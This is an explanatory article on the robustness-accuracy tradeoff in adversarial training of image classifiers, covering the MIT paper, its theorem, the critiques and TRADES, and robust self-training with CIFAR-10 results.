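# "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" and the debate over the robustness-accuracy tradeoff

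## The accuracy drop that the MIT paper set out to explain

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. Researchers have mostly judged classifiers by their standard accuracy, the share of unmodified test images they label correctly. Robust accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share they label correctly after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. A classifier can score above 90% on standard accuracy and close to zero on robust accuracy.

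In May 2018, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, by Tsipras, Santurkar, Engstrom, Turner and Mądry at MIT, argued that training a classifier to resist such attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary images. The paper measured this loss on three image datasets and proved that no classifier can avoid it on one artificial kind of data. A loss of standard accuracy that accompanies a gain in robust accuracy is called the robustness-accuracy tradeoff. The paper also reported a benefit of robust models, whose gradients highlight features that people recognise. Tsipras and Mądry had helped develop the leading method of robust training a year earlier, so they were partly studying a drawback of their own method.

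### Adversarial examples and the two risks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that label. They found one for every image and every network they tried. In one set of photographs, changes too faint to notice made the network AlexNet label every picture an ostrich. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% of images right under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

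Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple reason why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, which can be large when there are thousands of pixels. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

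The difference between ordinary and robust training comes down to two formulas. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the standard risk small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which images and labels come, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Robust training aims instead at a small adversarial risk:

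$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big],\qquad \Delta=\{\delta:\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\}$$

The attacker adds to the image the change $\delta$ from the permitted set $\Delta$ that raises the loss most. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, and $p$ determines how to measure the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every pixel value by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Under the ℓ2 norm, the size is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker can concentrate on a few pixels or spread over many.

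The label $y$ stays the same in the second formula because a change within the budget is assumed to be too small to alter what the picture shows. The attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so adversarial risk can never be lower than standard risk, and robust accuracy can never be higher than standard accuracy on the same images. The set $\Delta$ is chosen by convention and leaves out some changes that can also fool classifiers, such as small rotations. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right choice depends on the application.

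### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training means training on images that have been altered, within the budget, to raise the model's loss as much as possible. The version that Tsipras and colleagues used comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It finds the altered images by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

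$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x^{t},y;\theta))\big)$$

For each image in a training batch, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image $x$.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$, which gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction. Only the sign of the gradient matters here.
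4. Where a pixel has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection, $\Pi$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale.
6. Keep the correct label, compute the loss on the altered image, and update the network's weights to reduce it.

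When the same image comes up again, the weights have changed and the attack starts over. The fast gradient sign method, an earlier attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, needs less computation because it takes only one step of size $\varepsilon$.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues tested how far it falls short by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images, and the final losses for each image were nearly the same. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though a rare worse point could still exist. Robust accuracy measured with PGD is therefore an upper estimate, since a stronger attack could only lower it. Training with PGD is also slow, because each weight update needs several extra gradient computations.

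On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave the first substantial resistance to iterated attacks, but a wide network's standard accuracy fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network was 45.8% accurate. Some very small networks that could learn the task with ordinary training gave every image the same label after adversarial training.

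### The expectation that robustness would help

There had been reason to hope that adversarial training would raise standard accuracy. Engineers routinely add flipped or cropped copies of images to a training set so that the network learns to ignore differences that don't matter. This practice, called data augmentation, usually raises accuracy. Adversarial changes also leave the content of a picture alone, and they confuse the network the most. Tsipras and colleagues describe a popular view of adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation.

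Early results on MNIST fitted that view. Szegedy and colleagues brought the test error of a small network below 1.2% by mixing adversarial examples into its training, against 1.6% with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They got the improvement only when they also perturbed the network's internal layers. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed only the input and cut the error of a stronger network from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger version of that network overfitted without adversarial training and had an error of 1.14%. Adversarial training reduced this to an average of 0.78%. They warned, however, that adversarial training will worsen a model that already underfits, meaning that it cannot fit even its training data well.

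The first large test confirmed the warning. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using batches that were half clean and half adversarial. Standard accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. They suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which limits how closely a network fits its training data. This helps when labelled images are few and overfitting is the main problem. On ImageNet, the networks of the time still made many mistakes on their own training images, so further regularisation could hurt accuracy more than it helped.

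The loss was only 0.8 points, but the network gained little robustness. Kurakin and colleagues had trained it against one-step attacks. At a budget of 8/255, it labelled 74.5% of images correctly after a one-step attack and 3.0% after one of the iterated attacks they tried. When they included iterated attacks in training, standard accuracy fell significantly and the network still did not become robust.

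### Measurements on three datasets

Tsipras and colleagues used PGD training throughout the comparison. They tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with related classes merged into a few broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". They varied the perturbation budget and the number of training images for each dataset.

With few training images, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, more clearly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 or Restricted ImageNet. The MIT researchers suggest this may be because ignoring small pixel changes matters less for recognising photographs than for reading digits. With more training images, the gain shrank and eventually became a loss. On the full training sets, standard accuracy generally fell further as the allowed perturbations grew larger.

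The data-augmentation view has trouble explaining that reversal. With more data, the network can learn from real images what it would otherwise learn from altered ones, so augmentation should become unnecessary, but there is no obvious reason for augmentation to become harmful. The regulariser account of Kurakin and colleagues predicts some harm, and that a bigger network should lose less accuracy. A rough comparison supports this. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points of standard accuracy, while the much narrower one that Tsipras and colleagues trained lost 12.6. The results come from separate experiments, and even the wide network lost a good deal of accuracy, so network size seems to be part of the explanation, but perhaps not all of it.

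The CIFAR-10 results under the ℓ∞ norm show the size of the drop. Without adversarial training, the network had a standard accuracy of 92.20%, but its robust accuracy was 0.99% at a budget of 2/255 and practically zero at larger budgets. The table gives the results after training at each budget, either on adversarial images alone or on batches in which half the images were natural.

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard accuracy, adversarial only | Standard accuracy, half natural | Robust accuracy, adversarial only | Robust accuracy, half natural |
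|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 90.13% | 69.92% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 88.27% | 57.79% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 84.72% | 41.93% | 37.56% |

Each doubling of the budget slightly more than doubled the drop in standard accuracy, from 2.6 points to 5.7 and then 12.6. The robust accuracies can't be compared directly between rows, because each row has a stronger attacker than the one before.

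The half-natural batches tested whether standard accuracy had fallen only because the network never saw an unaltered image in training. If so, putting such images back, as Kurakin and colleagues had recommended, should have restored it. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about five points, to 84.72%, but remained well short of 92.20%, and robust accuracy dropped by more than four points, to 37.56%. On CIFAR-10, then, mixing in natural images mostly trades robust accuracy for standard accuracy.

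MNIST, by contrast, is weak evidence for an unavoidable conflict, because nearly all of the standard accuracy lost at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) could be recovered with little loss of robustness. Training on adversarial images alone lowered standard accuracy from 99.31% to 97.37%. Mixing in unmodified images raised it to 99.17%, while robust accuracy fell from 89.92% to 89.51%.

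On MNIST, adversarial training with small budgets slightly raised standard accuracy, from 99.31% to 99.36% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and to 99.41% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On a test set of 10,000 digits, those gains amount to five and ten images, too few to support a strong conclusion. They do fit the idea that adversarial training can act as useful data augmentation when the changes are mild and the task is easy.

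On CIFAR-10 too, training with a small perturbation budget reduced standard accuracy only slightly, at least under the ℓ2 norm. At a budget of 20/255, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 45.60% to 84.70% and lowered standard accuracy by 0.43 points. At 320/255, standard accuracy fell by more than 16 points. Any figure for the accuracy lost to adversarial training therefore depends on the budget and the norm.

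A concurrent study, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), found a related pattern in 18 ImageNet networks that had not been adversarially trained. Smaller changes to an image were generally enough to fool the more accurate networks. AlexNet was the hardest to fool, and NASNet, the most accurate, was among the easiest. The networks also differ in design, so the correlation cannot show that accuracy itself was the cause.

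### From "exists" to "may exist"

Tsipras and colleagues presented the paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in New Orleans in May 2019. In the conference abstract, they wrote that "there exists an inherent tension" between robustness and standard generalisation, meaning accuracy on new, unaltered data. When they revised the preprint in September 2019, they used the more cautious "may exist" in the summary posted with it but kept the firmer wording in the paper's own abstract.

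The "may" in the paper's title suits the image experiments. They show that PGD training lowered the standard accuracy of particular networks on CIFAR-10, but not whether another method or a larger network could have reached the same robustness without losing accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues relied on a theorem for the stronger claim that the conflict can come from the data themselves.

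## The proof that the two goals can conflict, and whether it applies to images

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues proved their theorem for an artificial task with two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. Each input is a list of $d+1$ numbers, called features, which depend on the label $y$ as follows:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

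The first feature matches the label with probability $p$, for example 95%. Each of the other $d$ features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, which is slightly on the label's side of zero.

Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. One weak feature has the same sign as the label about 51% of the time, which makes it almost useless alone. Averaging all 10,000 features reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03. The average therefore has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the direction opposite the label, so it predicts the label correctly about 99.87% of the time.

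Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, which is $2\eta$. Subtracting $0.06y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

| The classifier uses | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under this attack |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 51% | 49% |
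| The average of all weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Tsipras and colleagues call $x_1$ a robust feature and the others non-robust features. Both kinds help predict the label, but an attacker within the budget can make only the non-robust ones misleading.

### Why no classifier escapes the conflict

Combining both kinds of feature does not solve the problem. The Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the highest standard accuracy possible for a given distribution, reaches about 99.95% in this example, but its robust accuracy is below 1%. Theorem 2.1 in the MIT paper limits every other compromise too. If a classifier's standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then against an attacker with a budget of at least $2\eta$,

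$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p=0.95$, the limit on robust accuracy is $19\delta$. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier achieves by using only the strong feature.

The proof uses the attack from the example. After the attacker subtracts $2\eta y$ from each weak feature, the weak features of a +1 input have exactly the distribution that those of a −1 input normally have, and vice versa. Let $\alpha$ be the classifier's error rate on unmodified inputs whose strong feature matches the label, and $\beta$ its error rate on unmodified inputs whose strong feature doesn't, each averaged over the two labels. Its standard error is then $p\alpha+(1-p)\beta$.

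When a +1 input whose strong feature is right is attacked, that feature stays +1, but the weak features look like those of a −1 input. The classifier cannot distinguish it from an unmodified −1 input whose strong feature is wrong. It answers +1 on those unmodified inputs only when it makes a mistake. With both labels taken together, its accuracy is therefore $\beta$ on attacked inputs whose strong feature is right. The same reasoning gives $\alpha$ for attacked inputs whose strong feature is wrong, so robust accuracy is at most $p\beta+(1-p)\alpha$.

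The classifier is right on an attacked input only if it would be wrong on an identical input that had not been attacked. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of inputs and right in the other 95%. A classifier that accepts one percentage point of standard error on the rare inputs can therefore gain at most 19 points of robust accuracy on the common ones, and this ratio is the factor $p/(1-p)$ in the theorem.

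The limit holds for any classifier, including a neural network of any size and a classifier built with full knowledge of the data distribution. A shortage of training data, which other researchers have proposed as the cause of the tradeoff, therefore cannot explain the conflict here.

Theorem 2.2 describes what training finds for support vector machines, which are linear classifiers that add up the features with fixed weights and check the sign of the total. The theorem assumes a slightly larger $\eta$, at least $4/\sqrt{d}$, and $p$ of at most 0.975. Minimising the ordinary loss then gives more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial loss gives a classifier that uses only the strong feature, with both accuracies equal to $p$. A weight $w$ on a weak feature adds $\eta w$ to the average margin by which the classifier is right, but lets the attacker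 subtract $\varepsilon w$. When $\varepsilon$ is at least $2\eta$, the attacker can subtract more than the weight adds. In this setting, ordinary training will not produce a robust classifier even with unlimited data.

The two goals conflict only if $p$ is below 1. If $p$ were 1, the strong feature would always match the label, and a classifier could use it alone and be perfectly accurate and robust. For images, the corresponding question is whether the features that an attacker cannot reverse are enough to identify the class.

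### Whether a more complex classifier could do better

Nakkiran (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* that the cause could also lie in the classifiers. In the first example, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51. With 10,000 features, their sum averages 200 on the label's side of zero, with a standard deviation of about 100, so its sign matches the label about 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can move the sum by 5,000, enough to reverse its sign almost every time.

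Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier can bring its error under attack close to zero on this task, however many features there are. A slightly more complex classifier can do so by rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 and then adding up the results. The rounding undoes the attack completely, so the classifier keeps its 97.7% accuracy.

Rounding undoes the attack in Nakkiran's task but not in the MIT task. In Nakkiran's task, a value such as 0.6 never occurs naturally, so it reveals tampering, and the original value is easy to recover. The weak features in the MIT task are Gaussian and can take any value with or without an attack. Rounding each one to its sign would produce features that match the label 51% of the time without an attack and 49% of the time under attack. No further processing can recover the label from them, because the attack gives them the distribution they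 would normally have under the opposite label.

Rounding is a small addition to a linear classifier, so Nakkiran gave a second example in which robustness requires far more computation. One feature indicates the label directly, but so faintly that an attacker can erase it. The remaining features determine the label through a function that takes exponential time to compute. A standard classifier can use the first feature alone, while a robust one must compute the function. The examples prove that limits on the classifier can create a tradeoff even when the data allow both robustness and accuracy. They do not show that image classifiers are limited in this way, although the smaller accuracy loss of wide networks on CIFAR-10 is consistent with that explanation.

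Nakkiran accepted that the MIT task has no good robust classifier, but rejected that explanation for images because people seem to recognise them robustly. Tsipras and colleagues had considered this objection and pointed out that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They added that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for a benchmark, current models may still depend on non-robust features and lose accuracy when robust training removes them. This last reply is plausible, but it would mean that the loss comes from the models, much as Nakkiran suggested, and not from a conflict that the data make unavoidable.

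### Whether image classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested the data more directly by measuring the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two were 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and every test image was at least 0.220 from any training image of another class. The usual budget is 0.031, or about 8/255. After setting aside a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, they also found gaps of more than twice the usual budgets in MNIST, Restricted ImageNet and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

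If the classes themselves are this far apart, a rule that assigns each image to the class containing the nearest possible image is both accurate and robust. Suppose any two images from different classes differ by at least $2r$, and an attacker moves an image by less than $r$. The image is then less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the rule still gives the correct label. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an attacked image would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from the others. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

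That conclusion requires the gap to hold for all images that could occur, but the measurements cover only a finite sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this, but expected close pairs with different labels to be rare enough to allow high accuracy and robustness on the test sets. One of their own checks shows that a gap in a sample does not guarantee that any classifier can be accurate on new images. When they gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, differently labelled images were still at least 0.098 apart, more than twice the budget, even though no classifier can predict random labels on new images.

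A sample from the MIT distribution would pass the same test, even though Theorem 2.1 holds for that distribution. With 10,000 weak features, any two of 50,000 sampled inputs almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker's budget is 0.06. Yang and colleagues are right that the distribution's classes overlap, since a Gaussian feature can take any value under either label, but measuring distances in a sample would not reveal the overlap.

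The distance rule also doesn't provide a way to train a classifier, because it needs every possible image in each class, and a new cat picture may be far from every cat in the training set. To show that ordinary networks can represent a suitable classifier, Yang and colleagues trained one with access to the CIFAR-10 test images. It reached 100.00% standard and 99.99% robust accuracy on them. The network is therefore complex enough to fit those images robustly, but it might still fail on new ones.

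Without that access, robust networks did much worse on new images than on their training images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's standard accuracy fell from 99.84% on training images to 83.51% on test images, and its robust accuracy fell from about 93% to 43.51%. An ordinarily trained network lost only about six points of standard accuracy. Dropout raised both accuracies on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, it raised the adversarially trained network's standard accuracy to 85.20%, still well below the ordinary network's 93.81%, and slightly lowered its robust accuracy. The large gaps between training and test accuracy are better evidence against a purely inherent tradeoff than the distances are, because they show that much of the robustness these networks learn does not carry over to new images, a problem that more data or better training might reduce.

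Other work suggests that image classes do overlap. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) reports that human annotators can give uncertain labels to more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) estimated how much error such overlap makes unavoidable on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The estimates were 3.1% to 5.2% for standard error and 25.0% to 32.7% for robust error. The budget for CIFAR-10 was only 2/255. These figures contradict the idea that the classes are cleanly separated, but they also extrapolate from a finite sample to unseen images.

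### How far the conflict extends to other distributions

Later work has studied the tradeoff for more general data distributions. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the decision boundary of the best robust classifier with that of the Bayes-optimal one. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth enough. Both bounds require the classes' probability densities to be continuous and to separate steadily on either side of the boundary.

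A small movement of the boundary can still cause a large loss of accuracy, because many inputs may lie in the strip it crosses. In the smooth case, the bound's constant is typically proportional to the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and multiplying this by a budget of 8/255 gives about 96, on a scale where no pixel value can change by more than 1. Unless the remaining factor is very small, the bound is too loose to be useful for such images. In a version of the theorem for finite data, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the dimension.

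Morris and colleagues describe the MIT result as a conflict among linear classifiers and contrast it with their own result for flexible ones. This description fits Theorem 2.2 and Nakkiran's first example, but Theorem 2.1 covers every classifier. The two results are still compatible. The MIT distribution does not meet the continuity condition, because its strong feature takes only two values. The MIT theorem also applies to budgets of at least $2\eta$, while the newer bound is most informative as the budget shrinks towards zero. In the worked example, averaging the weak features is still about 97.7% accurate against an attacker with a budget of 0.01.

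In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (November 2026), Zhang, Peng and Yang studied the error rate itself. Their argument shows how the two goals can conflict without any special strong or weak features. Suppose that the more likely label changes from "cat" to "dog" within one narrow range of inputs and then changes back. A classifier that follows the change is accurate, but an attacker can push inputs across the edges of the range. A classifier that ignores the change removes those edges, but it mislabels the dogs inside the range. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for the hardest distributions that meet their conditions, attacks add error that remains even when the distribution is known.

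They also proved that, for some attack sizes, no method can make both standard error and error under attack shrink as fast as possible with more data. In their one-dimensional example with $n$ training samples, keeping the best standard rate increases the excess error under attack by a factor that grows only as $n^{1/24}$. Both errors still approach their minimum as data accumulate. These are worst-case results over a family of distributions, so they do not show how large the conflict is for photographs.

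*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) gives a clearer case of a loss that unlimited data cannot remove. It studies a simplified form of the transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. The model learns each new task from labelled examples in its input, without changing its weights. The two classes in each task are Gaussian clouds with opposite means. Kumano proved that adversarial training on many such tasks can bring a deep enough model to the best possible robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy can then stay below the best possible, even with infinitely many tasks and examples.

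The reason is easiest to see when the features are independent. For a feature with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$, the best weights are

$$\text{standard: }\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i}\qquad\qquad \text{robust: }\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}$$

where $\tau$ grows with the budget. Take one feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. They are equally informative, but the second is much easier to attack because its signal is so small. The standard classifier gives the second feature ten times the weight of the first. With an ℓ2 budget of about 0.51, $\tau$ is 1 and the robust classifier gives it only a fifth of the first feature's weight. Standard accuracy falls from 92% to 85%, while robust accuracy rises from about 1% to 69%. If all the features have the same variance, the two sets of weights are proportional to each other and nothing is lost.

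The conflict can also weaken when the features lie on a low-dimensional surface, so that a few underlying quantities determine many measurements. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2021) found that, for Gaussian mixtures and a related family of models with this structure, a classifier can be nearly optimal for standard and robust accuracy at once. The MIT example instead has thousands of weak features with independent noise.

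Kumano also trained six-layer non-linear transformers, the more usual kind, to distinguish pairs of image classes. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, another photograph dataset, standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, which is within the typical variation between runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. These models learned from limited data, so the experiments cannot show whether the losses in standard accuracy on photographs would persist with more data.

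## Reducing the accuracy cost: TRADES, extra data and the gap that remains

Even if some loss of standard accuracy is unavoidable, engineers can choose how much to accept, and better methods may buy more robustness for the same loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a training method called TRADES that makes the choice explicit. It starts from an identity:

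$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong, or one minus its standard accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across it and change the prediction. A classifier with 85% standard accuracy and 55% robust accuracy has a natural error of 15% and a boundary error of 30%.

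Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose labels alternate in strips of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because every input lies within $\varepsilon$ of an edge. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has no decision boundary, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

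### How TRADES works

Error rates are hard to minimise directly, because they jump when an input changes sides and otherwise stay flat. TRADES minimises a smooth substitute, averaged over the training images:

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x),f(x'))$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network gives to the classes. The first term is the usual loss on the unmodified image. The second penalizes the difference between the predictions for the image and for its altered copy $x'$, and $1/\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the loss on the altered image, so it cannot weight the two kinds of error separately.

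For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that a loss of this form limits how far robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error. They also proved that no tighter limit holds for every data distribution. The version for ten or more classes simplifies the formula and finds $x'$ only approximately, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee its results.

One training step on CIFAR-10 runs as follows.

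1. Take a batch of 128 images and add a tiny amount of random noise to a copy of each. Without the noise, the two predictions would be identical, and the gradient of their difference would be zero.
2. Alter each copy with ten PGD steps of size 0.007, within a budget of 0.031. The steps increase the difference between the two predictions, not the loss on the correct label.
3. Update the network's weights to reduce the usual loss on the unmodified image plus $1/\lambda$ times the difference between the two predictions.

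Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, with different values of $1/\lambda$:

| $1/\lambda$ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight grows, each added point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. The loss is about a quarter of a point for weights between 0.1 and 1, and almost nine tenths of a point between 1 and 5. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%.

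A larger network trained using TRADES with a weight of 6 reached 84.92% standard and 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the earlier network of Mądry and colleagues under the same 20-step attack. With a weight of 1, TRADES beat that network on both measures, with 88.64% and 49.14%. The margins are small, but they suggest that part of the accuracy lost to earlier adversarial training came from the training method.

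These robust accuracies were still overestimates because the attack was too weak. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into a standard suite called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth makes random changes and needs no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

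AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 models, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13 of them. The robust accuracy of TRADES fell to 53.08% and that of the Mądry network to 44.04%, so TRADES kept its lead of about nine points.

### How correctly labelled data can make a model worse

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, offered an explanation that needs neither overlapping classes nor a classifier that is too simple. In their account, the loss comes from having too few training examples. They show this with a model that predicts a number from three inputs:

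$$y=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2+\theta_3x_3$$

Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and 1, and the training set holds a single example, (0, 0, 1), with the target 1. Many sets of weights fit it perfectly. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that training picks the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, which here is the weights (0, 0, 1), so only the first weight is wrong.

Adding an altered example, (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1, forces the first two weights to add up to 1. The smallest weights that fit the data are now (½, ½, 1). The first weight is closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct before, is now off by ½.

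Whether this increases the error depends on how much each input varies. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. This happens even though the extra example has the correct target and the true weights fit both examples perfectly, because the preference for small weights spreads the correction evenly over two inputs with unequal variances. If the training examples covered all three directions, they would determine every weight, and the preference for small weights would have no effect.

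In a second example, which is closer to adversarial training, the true function is a staircase. A smooth curve through a few of its points is almost a straight line and has a small error. Adversarial training also requires the curve to be flat around each training point. This makes the curve bend to follow the local steps, and it ends up far from the true function where training points are rare.

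### Robust self-training

If scarce data cause the loss, more data should reduce it, and the extra images may not need human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with a method called robust self-training:

1. Train a standard network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a robust network on both sets together.

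The labels from the second step are mostly right, because standard networks are accurate on unmodified images. The unlabelled images also give the robust network more inputs around which its predictions should be stable, and checking stability does not require a correct label.

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that a version of this method removes the tradeoff in linear regression. It chooses the fit whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the standard model, among all fits that match the labelled data and are stable under the allowed changes. The method uses the unlabelled inputs to find which directions vary most and avoids large corrections in those directions. In the three-input example, with only the one altered point to fit, it would choose 10/11 and 1/11 for the first two weights. The error would fall to about 0.09, below the original 1.

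According to the theorem, the resulting standard error is never higher than the standard model's, and the robust error equals the standard error. The theorem assumes noiseless targets, unlimited unlabelled data and a true linear function that the attacker's changes do not affect. These assumptions rule out the kind of conflict that Tsipras and colleagues built into their distribution.

For the experiments on CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues used an image classifier to select 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself came. Raghunathan and colleagues compared several methods on the same architecture, at a budget of 8/255 and under a 20-step attack:

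| Training method | Extra unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images raised the standard and robust accuracy of both robust methods. With TRADES, standard accuracy was still 5.5 points below that of ordinary training. It was 6.7 points below that of ordinary self-training, which is the fairer comparison because it used the same extra images. AutoAttack later lowered the TRADES version's measured robust accuracy to 59.53%.

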